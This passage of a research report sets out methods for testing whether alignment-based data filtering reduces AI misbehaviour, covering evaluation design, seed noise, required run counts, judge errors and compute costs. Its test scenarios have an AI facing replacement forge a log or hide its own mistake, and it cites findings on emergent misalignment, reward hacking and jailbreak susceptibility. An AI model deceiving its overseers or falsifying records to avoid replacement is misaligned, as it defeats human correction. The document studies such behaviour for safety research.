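|---|---|---|
| Recall | Ask what AI systems tend to do when their owners plan to replace them | The documents changed what the model expects of AI systems |
| Familiar choices | Offer a warehouse program facing replacement a choice between honesty and forging a log | The model applies those expectations in situations like the ones it read about |
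| New choices | Use questions about deception from sources that played no part in the rubric or the data | The effect extends beyond the original situations |
| Open conversation | Over several turns, press the model to hide its own mistake, and have an independent judge and people grade the replies | The effect reaches conduct that nobody has reduced to two options |
| Agent task | Give the model tools and a job in which it discovers its own error in a log it can edit, then check the log | The effect changes what the model does when it can act |

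The recall step mainly checks that the training worked. Google DeepMind's early models learned to name the intended traits before they reliably showed those traits in conversation, so a positive result on recall is weak evidence about behavior. But if recall is the same in every arm, differences on the later steps are more likely to be noise.

Test conversations need several turns because some failures can't appear in a single turn. For example, a model has to give a correct answer before it can abandon that answer when the user objects. Google DeepMind used an auditor model that adjusted its strategy before each of five turns, increasing the pressure or trying another approach.

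Agent tasks require a check that the model can still do the work. The DeepMind researchers found that training without examples of tool use could make a model worse at using tools, and that the model sometimes gave a made-up excuse for not using them. Such a model might leave the log alone because it can't edit it. The models in each arm should therefore also attempt a harmless task with the same tools.

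Varying what the model gains by misbehaving is also useful. In the charter experiment, the model with 164 conflicting examples became much less likely to follow the rules as it had more to gain by breaking them, while the model without those examples hardly changed. A test at only one level of gain could have made the two models look more alike or more different than they were. The AI system's name matters too. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the system was not called Claude.

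A study needs to go only as far up the ladder as the developer's intended claim requires. Testing on new choices can be enough to show a training effect in a base model. Showing that the score improves a finished assistant requires testing with open conversations and agent tasks after post-training. Developers should name the deciding test before they see any results, because with five steps and two stages of training, there is a good chance that one comparison will look favorable by luck.

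Small models may be unable to complete the ladder. Tice and colleagues used two-option questions partly because their 6.9-billion-parameter models could not handle long tasks with tools. A developer with models of that size can still test new choices, but would have to repeat the comparison on a more capable model before claiming that the score makes an agent less likely to forge a log.

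## How much noise to expect and how many runs are needed

Suppose a developer trains one model with the flagged documents removed and a control model with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed. On the test questions, the filtered model chooses to forge the log 17% of the time and the control model 20%. Removing the flagged documents could have caused the 3-point difference, but so could chance. If the developer trained the control model again with another random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, it might choose to forge the log 17% or 23% of the time.

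Chance enters a training test at several points, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Source of noise | What could have turned out differently | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Document scores | The judge could have flagged other documents | Grading documents several times, or a better rubric |
| Random control | The control arm could have lost other documents | A new random selection for every run |
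| Training run | Other starting weights or another data order could have produced another model | More runs per arm |
| Test questions | Equally good questions could have given another rate | More questions, with the same ones for every arm |
| Sampled answers | The model could have answered the same question differently | More answers per question |
| Judge of answers | Another judge could have graded the answers differently | A second judge and human checks |

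Reducing one kind of noise usually does nothing to reduce the others. For example, if a developer trains ten models on the same filtered dataset, all ten share any mistakes the judge made when it flagged the documents.

### How much identically trained models differ

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this variation for a safety test. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds each. They gave each model the same safety post-training twice, with the data in a different order each time, and measured how often the resulting 150 models went along with harmful requests. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining seed 32% and the post-training seed 19%, so about half of the variance came from the seeds.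 This split is a rough estimate, since the 95% interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%.

The data contributed a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, the pretraining seed 2.7 and the post-training seed 2.1. Drawing new answers from the same model contributed only 0.15. Across models trained from scratch on the same data, with new seeds at both stages, the rate therefore has a standard deviation of √(2.7² + 2.1²), or about 3.4 points. The 25 datasets differed in their sources as well as their filtering, so removing a small share of flagged documents from one corpus would probably have less effect than switching from one dataset to another.

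Results also vary between seeds in studies of emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. The insecure code made two of the models significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others with only one seed. On Llama 3.1 70B, the effect was twice as large with one seed as with the other, and only the larger effect was significant, so a single run could have led to either conclusion about whether this model was vulnerable.

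*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven training methods on models deliberately made misaligned. Over 602 runs, the standard deviation of the change in misalignment was often larger than the average change, so the paper mainly reports how often misalignment fell instead of by how much. Part of that spread came from differences between the models rather than between seeds.

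In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), results varied much more between training runs than between two tests of the same trained model. Training a model on a style of response made its answers more stereotyped by 1.24, 0.57 or 0.66 points, depending on the seed. Testing one of the trained models a second time changed its score by 0.013 points.

Some evidence points to less variation. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes and found language modeling largely stable, with some exceptions. But that study examined performance on standard tasks and the models' internals. Even when those are stable, a misalignment rate can move by 3 points, which is at least as large as the 2 or 3 point effect a filter might have.

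### Why more test questions cannot replace more training runs

To find out whether one version of the data produces better models than another, a developer needs to train several models on each version. Two models and enough questions are sufficient only for comparing those two models. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a study of how models learn to solve hard problems, distinguishes between training seeds, which produce new models, and evaluation seeds, which produce new answers from the same model. The variation from the two differed by a factor of about fifty.

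Suppose that each arm has n training runs and that every model answers the same Q questions k times each. If the judge of answers makes no mistakes, the variance of the difference between the arms is roughly

(2/n) × (σ² + s²/(Qk)) + τ²/Q.

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, s is the standard deviation of a single answer around the model's average for that question, and τ describes how much the effect of the data differs from question to question. Adding questions shrinks the two terms that contain Q, but 2σ²/n shrinks only with more runs.

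Suppose σ is 3 points, s is 40 points (about right for a yes-or-no outcome that occurs 20% of the time), and τ is zero, meaning the effect is the same on every question. With one run per arm, 200 questions and 20 answers to each question, the difference between the arms has a standard deviation of 4.34 points. Using 2,000 questions instead lowers it to 4.25. Keeping 200 questions but training a second model for each arm lowers it to 3.07.

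Too few questions can still make a test unreliable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), one measure of the largest gap between training runs, on a 100-point scale, was 16 to 17 points with 24 questions but 2 to 5 points with more than 200. The models had answered each of the 24 questions 100 times, so extra answers did not make up for the lack of questions.

Comparing models question by question also helps, because some questions elicit bad behavior from every model and others from none. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of the problems, the smallest difference that a comparison of their overall scores can detect is about 11 points. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between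 2 and 4. On most of the tests that Wang examined, the noise from sampled answers was larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging answers was worth the effort. Both methods make it easier to tell two trained models apart, but neither reduces the variation between training runs.

The error bars in the alignment pretraining study have the same limitation. Tice and colleagues calculated them as standard errors over the eight versions of each question, so the bars measure how much the result depends on the wording and the order of the options. But all eight versions went to the same trained model, so the bars don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. The researchers write that limited resources ruled out repeated seeds, and they point to evidence that training is surprisingly stable.

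A rough calculation shows which of the reported changes are too large to attribute to noise. If a single run's score has a standard deviation (σ) of 3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. With no real effect, that difference would be within about 8 points of zero 95% of the time. The 36-point fall from adding aligned documents and the 14-point fall from the blocklist are both well outside this range. The 6-point rise from adding misaligned documents and the blocklist's 4-point benefit after post-training are within it, so they could be noise.

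### Calculating the number of runs

Let Δ be the true effect of the filter compared with the random control. With n runs per arm and enough questions and answers to ignore the other noise, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond this line:

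Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ².

If the standard deviation between runs is, for example, 3 points, detecting a 5-point effect requires 15.7 × 9/25 = 5.7 runs per arm, which rounds up to 6. Detecting a 2-point effect requires 15.7 × 9/4 = 35.3 runs per arm, which rounds up to 36. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

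The next table repeats the calculation for measured values of σ. The last row comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), which measured the accuracy, rather than the alignment, of models fine-tuned to reason in Greek.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm for a 5-point effect | Runs per arm for a 2-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 points (Chang and colleagues, post-training seeds only) | 3 | 18 |
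| 3 points (illustrative) | 6 | 36 |
| 3.4 points (Chang and colleagues, seeds of both stages) | 8 | 46 |
| 4.4 points (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | 13 | 76 |

The first row applies when every arm starts from the same base model, as in most fine-tuning experiments. Sharing a base model removes the variation from pretraining, but the result holds only for that model. For a test in pretraining, a developer could train several assistants from each pretrained model, which takes much less compute than pretraining again. With the figures from Chang and colleagues, four assistants per pretrained model would lower the standard deviation from 3.4 to 2.9 points, but adding more could never lower it below the 2.7 points that come from the pretraining seed.

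The formula slightly understates the number of runs needed when n is small, because the developer also has to estimate σ from the same few runs. For the 5-point effect in the second row, 7 runs would be safer than 6. More runs are possible in fine-tuning. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 per condition, which would be enough to detect an effect of about 3.4 points if σ were 3.

Choosing σ is the hard part. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same configuration three times and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Before running this check, they had spent several weeks building new datasets to improve the model, and every gain or decline they had interpreted was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest runs. Their estimate of σ is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7. Across that interval, the number of runs per arm needed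 to detect a 5-point effect ranges from 4 to more than 480.

Pooling the arms gives a more precise estimate of the noise. If a developer trains three models in each of six arms, and the runs vary about equally in every arm, an estimate of 3 points from all 18 models would have an interval from about 2.2 to 5 points. The Greek results are a further reason for caution. Two runs were nearly identical and the third collapsed, which suggests that training occasionally goes wrong instead of varying evenly around an average. In that case, averages of a few runs are less reliable than the formula assumes.

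Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to estimate noise without training more models. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, and evaluated checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between models within each set of ten also tended to fluctuate a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run. This fluctuation explained 82% of the differences between benchmarks in noise from starting weights and 86% of the differences in noise from data order.

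They also divided the spread of scores between models by this fluctuation to get a signal-to-noise ratio. On benchmarks with a higher ratio, small models' scores more accurately predicted which of two datasets would be better for a larger model, with a correlation of 0.79 between the ratio and prediction accuracy.

A developer could use the same ratio to choose between alignment tests before doing repeated runs. However, the study covered knowledge, mathematics and programming, not alignment, and its correlations show only which benchmarks are noisier than others. Checkpoints from the end of one run share its starting weights and most of its training, so their scores probably fluctuate by less than σ, and using that fluctuation in the formula would give too few runs.

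### When the document scores are wrong

The judge's mistakes make the arms more alike, which shrinks the effect the test has to detect. How much it shrinks depends on whether the developer removes or adds the flagged documents.

In an illustrative corpus of 10,000 documents, 500 (5%) would make the model worse. The judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 400 harmful documents and 475 harmless ones, or 8.75% of the corpus, and 46% of the flagged documents are harmful. Removing all 875 leaves 9,125 documents, of which 100 (1.1%) are harmful.

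Recall is the share of harmful documents that the judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. With 80% recall and 46% precision, this judge is a decent filter, since removing the documents it flags lowers the harmful share of the corpus from 5% to 1.1%. It is much less useful for an addition test, because more than half of the documents added as harmful would be harmless.

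Changing the judge's error rates shows which kind of mistake matters for each design:

| Harmful documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Harmful share of the flagged documents | Harmful share left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 5% | 30% | 3.2% |

Doubling the false alarms hardly affects the filtered corpus, because it only removes some more harmless text, which makes up most of the corpus. Halving recall leaves almost three times as much harmful text behind. The two changes are equally bad for an addition test, where the added set is 30% harmful in both cases.

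These errors increase the number of training runs needed. If the misalignment rate rises in proportion to the harmful share of the data, and a perfect score would produce a 5-point effect in either design, then a removal test using the judge in the first row would show about 78% of this effect, or 3.9 points, because the harmful share falls by 3.9 points instead of 5. An addition test would show about 43%, or 2.1 points. With σ at 3 points, the removal test would need 10 runs per arm instead of 6, and the addition test would need 31. The removal test would do worse than this if the data is as redundant as the career advice was.

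The judge that grades the trained models' answers also makes mistakes. If it catches 80% of misaligned answers and wrongly marks 5% of aligned ones as misaligned, true rates of 20% and 15% become measured rates of 20% and 16.25%. The difference between the rates shrinks by a quarter, but so does the variation between runs, so the number of runs needed stays about the same. Judge errors distort the comparison more when they differ between the arms. For example, a model trained on filtered data might phrase its bad advice more politely, and the judge might miss more of it.

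Having the same judge grade the answers again will not reveal such errors. Schreiber and Goldstein found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same grade 94% of the time when it graded an answer twice. Its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini was only moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Paulo and colleagues found closer agreement between their two judges, with a correlation of about 0.9.

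### Setting a floor for ordinary drift

With enough questions, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. Chen and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model on 200 questions per kind of misbehavior, with 20 answers each, and found that a shift of about half a percentage point could be significant. Fine-tuning on harmless data can cause a shift of that size, so they counted misbehavior as having increased only if the result met two conditions.

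The first part is a paired significance test. For each question, the researchers subtracted the original model's rate of misaligned answers from the fine-tuned model's rate. They applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. The test suits this data because on most questions the model almost never chooses the misaligned answer, so the rates are far from normally distributed.

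The second part is a minimum size for the average shift. The researchers fine-tuned each model on six harmless sets of factual questions and answers, covering education, health, geography, law, astronomy and music theory, and measured how much the misalignment rate moved each time. The floor for each kind of misbehavior is

floor = average drift + K × standard deviation of the drift.

For each model, they chose the smallest K that kept false alarms at or below 5% on average. To measure false alarms, they set the floor with three of the six harmless datasets and checked how often the other three crossed it, for all 20 ways of dividing the six.

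Suppose the average drift is 0.4 points, its standard deviation is 0.3 points, and K is 3. The floor is then 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.3 points, so a 1-point increase would not count, however small its p-value.

Unlike the significance test, the floor accounts for run-to-run variation. The six harmless fine-tunes are separate training runs, so their spread reflects this variation as well as differences between the datasets. But six runs give only a rough estimate of that spread, and an unlucky run on a seventh harmless dataset could still cross the floor. To check whether their verdicts depended on the number of sampled answers, the researchers simulated new answers at the measured rates, and only 2.2% of the verdicts changed. The simulation kept the trained models fixed, so it doesn't show how many verdicts would change if the models were fine-tuned again.

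For an alignment score, random control arms serve the same purpose as the harmless fine-tunes. A developer could remove several different random selections of documents, train a model on each remainder, and measure how much the misalignment rates vary. A filter whose effect is within that variation has not done better than chance, even if the question-by-question test gives a tiny p-value.

### The audit of the UltraChat models

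The conversation audit of GPT-4.1 shows how easily a large number of test results can make an estimate look more precise than it is. After filtering the UltraChat data, Chen and colleagues audited the fine-tuned models with Petri, an open-source Anthropic tool in which one language model holds a simulated conversation with the model under test and another judges the transcript. They used GPT-5.5 for both roles. They ran 100 starting instructions for each of 15 kinds of misbehavior, which gave 1,500 conversations per model, each with up to 30 turns. The judge rated how concerning the model's behavior was on a scale from 1 to 10.

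| Version of GPT-4.1 | Average grade (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 2.82 |
| Forecast-based filter | 2.91 |
| Plain classifier filter | 2.94 |
| No filtering | 2.95 |
| Random half of the data | 3.04 |

The order looks encouraging for the forecast-based filter, but the original error bars were too small because they treated the 1,500 conversations as independent. Conversations about the same kind of misbehavior tend to receive similar grades. Resampling whole kinds of misbehavior instead of single conversations made the error bars 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide. For estimating these differences, the 1,500 conversations gave only about as much information as 140 to 220 independent ones.

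With the wider intervals, none of the fine-tuned versions differed reliably from the original GPT-4.1. The forecast-based version's grade was 0.09 higher than the original's (interval −0.20 to +0.40). Comparing the fine-tuned versions with each other was more precise because they all had the same starting instructions. In these comparisons, only the forecast-based version's advantage over the version trained on a random half of the data remained reliable, with a grade 0.12 lower (interval −0.25 to −0.01). Its advantages over no filtering (0.04) and over the plain classifier (0.03) were indistinguishable from zero.

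Even the surviving result is weak evidence for the filter. The random half was not a size-matched control. The interval only just excludes zero and would probably include it after correcting for three comparisons. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only once on each version of the data, so the intervals do not include run-to-run variation. In shorter audits of up to 10 turns, the filter showed no benefit over unfiltered data.

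### Many comparisons and fixing the analysis in advance

A study that tests all five steps of the evaluation ladder before and after post-training makes ten comparisons between the filter and the random control. If the filter has no effect and the comparisons are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Scores on related evaluations tend to be correlated, which lowers this chance somewhat, but extra arms and thresholds raise it.

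The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Africa and Mani tested seven training methods on four kinds of misbehavior, so their 28 comparisons each required a p-value below 0.0018. Two of their methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) in 74% of runs, but the p-value of 0.019 met only the uncorrected 5% threshold. When they pooled all the methods that generate new training answers, 63% of 175 runs showed a reduction, and this result met the corrected threshold.

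Correcting for ten comparisons would raise the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point effect from 6 per arm to 10, again assuming σ is 3 points. The developer can avoid this correction by naming a single deciding comparison in advance and reporting the others as exploratory.

Choosing the test after seeing the results can unintentionally inflate an effect. Emergent misalignment is a real phenomenon, but the original study became known for eight questions that its researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

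A written plan should therefore settle the rubric, the share of documents to remove, the arms, the deciding test and the smallest effect that would matter. It should also fix the number of runs, because a developer who checks the p-value after each new run and stops once it falls below 0.05 will find false effects far more than 5% of the time.

The plan also needs a rule for failed runs. If one model in three collapses, as in the Greek experiment, a developer might dismiss the collapse as a glitch when it makes the filter look bad but count it when it happens in the control arm. The rule should identify failed runs by a measure other than the misalignment rate, such as the training loss or the share of incoherent answers, and apply equally to every arm.

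Kirouane and Petrocheilos set their success criteria before a later round of reinforcement learning. One aim was to make the model obey more often when a user told it to think in English. The rate rose by 9.1 points, which they considered a real improvement, but they reported that the result fell short of their threshold.

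## What the test costs and which cheaper tests can replace it

Twelve runs per arm are affordable for fine-tuning, but almost nobody could afford them for pretraining. Training each of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens took about 20,000 H100 hours. Two arms of 12 such models would take 480,000 H100 hours, or 20 days on a thousand H100s.

For a model of a given size, computation is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. Training on a billion tokens therefore takes about 20,000/550 = 36 hours of computation, which gives a rough basis for estimating shorter stages.

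| Stage | Tokens per run | H100 hours per run | Two arms of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | 550 billion | 20,000 | 480,000 |
| Midtraining only | 50 billion | 1,800 | 44,000 |
| Continued training after midtraining | 1 billion | 36 | 870 |
| Supervised post-training | 4 billion | 145 | 3,500 |
| Fine-tuning on 5,900 short examples | 1.8 million | 0.06 | 1.5 |

The last row is based on 300 tokens per example and excludes the time to load the model. The midtraining figure is probably a little low, because that stage used longer texts, which need more computation per token.

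Post-training is easy to overlook when estimating the compute the test needs. If a developer adds documents in a final billion tokens of training and then turns each model into an assistant, supervised post-training uses four times as much compute as the stage being tested. The 24 runs then take about 4,400 hours instead of 870, though 4,400 hours is still less than a quarter of what one full run takes.

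### Scoring the documents and testing the models

In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to annotate documents for properties such as quality and safety. Their 4-billion-parameter model handles 27 documents per second on one H100, or a million documents in 10.3 hours. Based on their throughput figures, the average document seems to have had about 1,060 tokens, so a corpus of 550 billion tokens would contain about 520 million documents and take about 5,400 H100-hours to score. That is roughly a quarter of the compute for a full training run, but the developer scores the corpus only once, because all arms use the same scores.

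A smaller judge doesn't save much time. The 0.6-billion-parameter version takes 7 hours per million documents, and its agreement with Gemini 3 Pro's annotations drops from 0.779 to 0.729. A large commercial judge is far too expensive for a whole corpus. According to *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that filtered web text down to primary-school level, grading all of FineWeb-Edu at Gemini Flash prices would cost about $46 million.

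The usual solution is to train a small classifier on a sample of the judge's grades, as FineWeb-Edu did. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to label 104.6 million documents, then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter classifier on those labels. The classifier agreed with the reference labels no better after 82 billion training tokens than after 12 billion, so a much smaller sample would have been enough.

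Scoring can still take many hours when flagged documents are rare. If the judge flags 1% of the corpus and the developer wants 500 million tokens of flagged text for an addition test, the judge has to process 50 billion tokens. This takes about 490 hours, more than half the total for the 24 short training runs.

Multiple-choice tests take little compute by comparison. Each of Tice and colleagues' models answered 33,392 prompts. At 300 tokens per prompt, that is about 10 million tokens, which an H100 can process in minutes. Chen and colleagues collected up to 64,000 multiple-choice answers per model for their forecasting benchmark, and fine-tuning was still their largest cost.

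Conversation audits take more computation than multiple-choice tests. Chen and colleagues audited GPT-4.1 with 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns each. Auditing 24 models the same way would take up to 1.08 million turns, with a leading model playing the user throughout. It makes sense to run multiple-choice tests on every model and save long audits for the few comparisons that will determine whether to use the score.

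### Training only the last stage

The closest substitute for a full training run is to start from an existing checkpoint and change only the data used in the last part of training. The model is the right size and the documents keep their original format, but the model trains on them only in that last part.

Tice and colleagues tested how much timing matters by adding synthetic documents at different stages of training. They trained some models on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread over pretraining and midtraining. They trained others on 500 million tokens, either during midtraining or in a final billion tokens of continued training, half of which was repeated midtraining text.

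For documents about well-behaved AI systems, adding them only in the final billion tokens of training gave a good estimate of the effect of adding them throughout. The finished assistants had a misalignment rate of 15.2% with the late addition, 13.2% with the documents added throughout, and 35% without them. The late addition therefore produced about nine-tenths of the improvement with a tenth of the synthetic text.

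Adding documents about misaligned AI systems throughout training lowered misalignment in the finished assistant, while some late additions raised it. A developer who ran only the late test would have concluded that these documents were harmful, which the full run did not confirm. Each condition had only one training run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Late training can also hide side effects. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, the finished model scored 74% when aligned documents were added throughout training, 83% with either late addition, and 85% with none. The researchers suspect a different data order contributed to the drop to 74%.

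Late training can't undo earlier training, which is a problem for anyone planning a filter. Removing flagged documents from the last billion tokens leaves them in the other 549 billion. The comparison of stages included no filtered models, so it supports using late training to test the effect of adding documents, but not of removing them.

### Training smaller models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can identify the best pretraining data for larger ones. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three seeds. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. With small models of 150 million parameters, this held for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Eight methods of extrapolating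 from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computation.

By a common approximation, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. If the chips run as efficiently as they did for Tice and colleagues, training a 150-million-parameter model on 15 billion tokens takes about 12 H100 hours, and training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 530. Chips tend to run less efficiently when training small models.

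How well small models predict the better dataset depends heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, they predicted it with about 100,000 times less computation than the large runs needed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained versions of the large models. It is unknown where a test of misalignment would fall between these extremes.

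A small model may answer almost every question wrong, but the probability it gives to the right answer can still show which dataset it learned more from. Using such probabilities, experiments with small models correctly predicted which dataset would be better for larger models in more than 80% of pairs on five benchmarks, with 0.01% of the computation needed to train the larger models. The same technique should be useful for alignment tests, which could record the probability a model gives to the misaligned option instead of counting how often the model chooses it.

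The 80% figure is probably too high for testing a filter. Many of the 25 datasets came from different sources, whereas a filtered dataset and its random control share most of their documents. The more similar two datasets are, the more easily noise can reverse their ranking.

Training settings can reverse it too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of the same web corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The original version was better at one learning rate, and the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one. Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate η, which changes the loss on a test set by approximately

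−η (g_test · g_data) + ½ η² (g_dataᵀ H g_data).

Here g_test and g_data are the gradients of the loss on the test set and on the training data, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss. The first term measures how much a step that fits the training data also lowers the test loss. The second term measures how much of that gain the step loses by overshooting.

For example, suppose g_test · g_data is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, and g_dataᵀ H g_data is 8 for A and 2 for B. With η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079, so A looks better. With η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, so B looks better.

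The researchers therefore recommend training small models with a very low learning rate, at which the second term hardly matters. Across 23 datasets, using a rate at least 30 times lower than usual raised the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model to over 0.95. But they ranked the datasets by loss, not by alignment. A model trained at such a low rate changes very little and might never forge a log, so an alignment test would again have to rely on the probabilities the model gives to answers.

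The developers of Beam, a model that uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, compared datasets by training a series of smaller models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that models using fewer than 0.5 billion parameters per token gave little useful information. When the researchers divided web text into 20 quality tiers, the smallest models did best when trained on the top three, while the largest test models did best with the top six. The researchers kept nine tiers for Beam. A threshold chosen on a small model may therefore be too strict for a large one.

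Part of the reason is that a large model may repeat its best data several times, while a small model trained on the same corpus never runs out of new text. The Beam researchers corrected for this by shrinking the available data in proportion to each model's training length, so that every model repeated its sources equally often.

Results from a small model may transfer more reliably to a larger one when the two are closer in size. In *MergeMix* (2026), a midtraining mix chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model also worked well for a 16-billion-parameter model. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the rankings of selected fine-tuning datasets had a correlation of 0.82 between models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

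All of these results concern knowledge, reasoning and other abilities, and they may not hold for alignment. For example, a small model that can't use tools can't misuse them. The nearest evidence on alignment comes from Chen and colleagues, who asked language models to predict how fine-tuning on a dataset would affect a stronger model. Showing them the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same data raised ranking accuracy from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first weaker model. Weaker models therefore provide some information about stronger ones, but far from enough to replace testing the stronger models.

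### Fine-tuning and influence scores

Twelve small fine-tuning runs take less than an hour of chip time, so the developer can run many arms and seeds. If the score is meant for fine-tuning data, these runs test it directly. The case for using them as a substitute for pretraining is much weaker, because nobody seems to have checked whether the same alignment grades predict the effects of documents in both stages. Web prose is also an awkward format for fine-tuning an assistant, and Vetter and colleagues got incoherent answers when they used it.

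Influence scores can estimate the effects of many documents without retraining for each one. They require a gradient for every document, which takes about as much computation as training on it. Scoring the whole 550-billion-token corpus would therefore take about as much computation as a full training run, but scoring a sample of a million documents would take only about 40 hours.

Paulo and colleagues reduced the computing resources they needed by calculating gradients only for the small set of weights they fine-tuned and compressing those gradients with a random projection. They also tried simpler measures, such as the length of each example and the model's loss on it, but these were poor indicators of an example's effect.

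The retraining experiments are good evidence that influence scores work in fine-tuning, though less well when the scores come from another model. But the method needs answers from a model that already misbehaves, so influence scores are most useful after a first experiment has produced the behavior. The developer can then check, on a sample of documents, whether the judge gave its worst grades to the most influential ones. If it didn't, the rubric probably needs work before any larger run.

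### Can label agreement replace training?

Checking grades against human labels takes very few resources, and one recent study suggests it can be a good guide. The Beam researchers compared four text-quality classifiers, two of their own and two public ones from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. They tested label agreement on a natural sample of web pages labeled by a judge, a small set of difficult documents chosen by hand, and a ranking of about 100 documents by a stronger judge.

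| Test of label agreement | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Beam, simple word-based | Beam, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sample (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Difficult documents (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking (rank correlation) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

They then trained models on data selected with each classifier and reported that the classifiers ranked in the same order. Training on data selected with DCLM's classifier would have taken 35% more computation to reach the same loss as training on data selected with Beam's final one, well above the 5% difference they treat as noise. They also checked the loss on code and scientific text, where changing the selection of ordinary web pages should have made little difference. An alignment study could include a similar test that the filter should not affect.

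The result supports using agreement to separate good classifiers from poor ones, but agreement is less helpful when classifiers are close in quality. DCLM's classifier beat FineWeb-Edu's on the difficult documents and lost to it on the other two tests, so their ranking depends on which labels the developer trusts. Beam's classifiers also had an advantage on the natural sample, because the same judge labeled that sample and their training data.

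In other experiments, agreement was a poor guide to how well a filter would select training data. In *DataComp-LM*, the filter that agreed best with people selected worse training data than several simpler filters, and Paulo and colleagues' near-perfect detector of bad advice filtered data no better than their influence scores did.

A weaker example comes from *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026), which used a classifier trained on French as the reference for judging French web pages. A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked the pages similarly (correlation 0.88), but a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pages it selected had higher average accuracy than one trained on the reference classifier's selection. Treating every disagreement with the reference as a mistake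 would have made the better classifier look worse. This is only weak evidence about how far to trust people's labels, because the reference was another classifier rather than human readers.

Agreement may have worked for Beam and not elsewhere because Beam's final classifier was far ahead of the public ones on every test. In *DataComp-LM*, the best filter led several simpler ones by only about 9 points, a gap small enough for other differences between the selections to matter more. These results all concern text quality. The link could be weaker still for alignment, because readers can recognize a confusing page more easily than they can predict what a model will learn from a story.

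### Forecasting the result from the data

A reliable forecast would cost less than any training run. Chen and colleagues' trained forecaster had an AUC of 0.801, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for leading models given only a prompt.

It works in three steps. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Another model uses the report to rate how coherently the data pushes toward each kind of misbehavior. A logistic regression then combines the rating for the misbehavior in question with three other numbers:

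- the dataset's highest rating for any misbehavior,
- how often this misbehavior increased in earlier training runs, and
- how often the target model already shows it.

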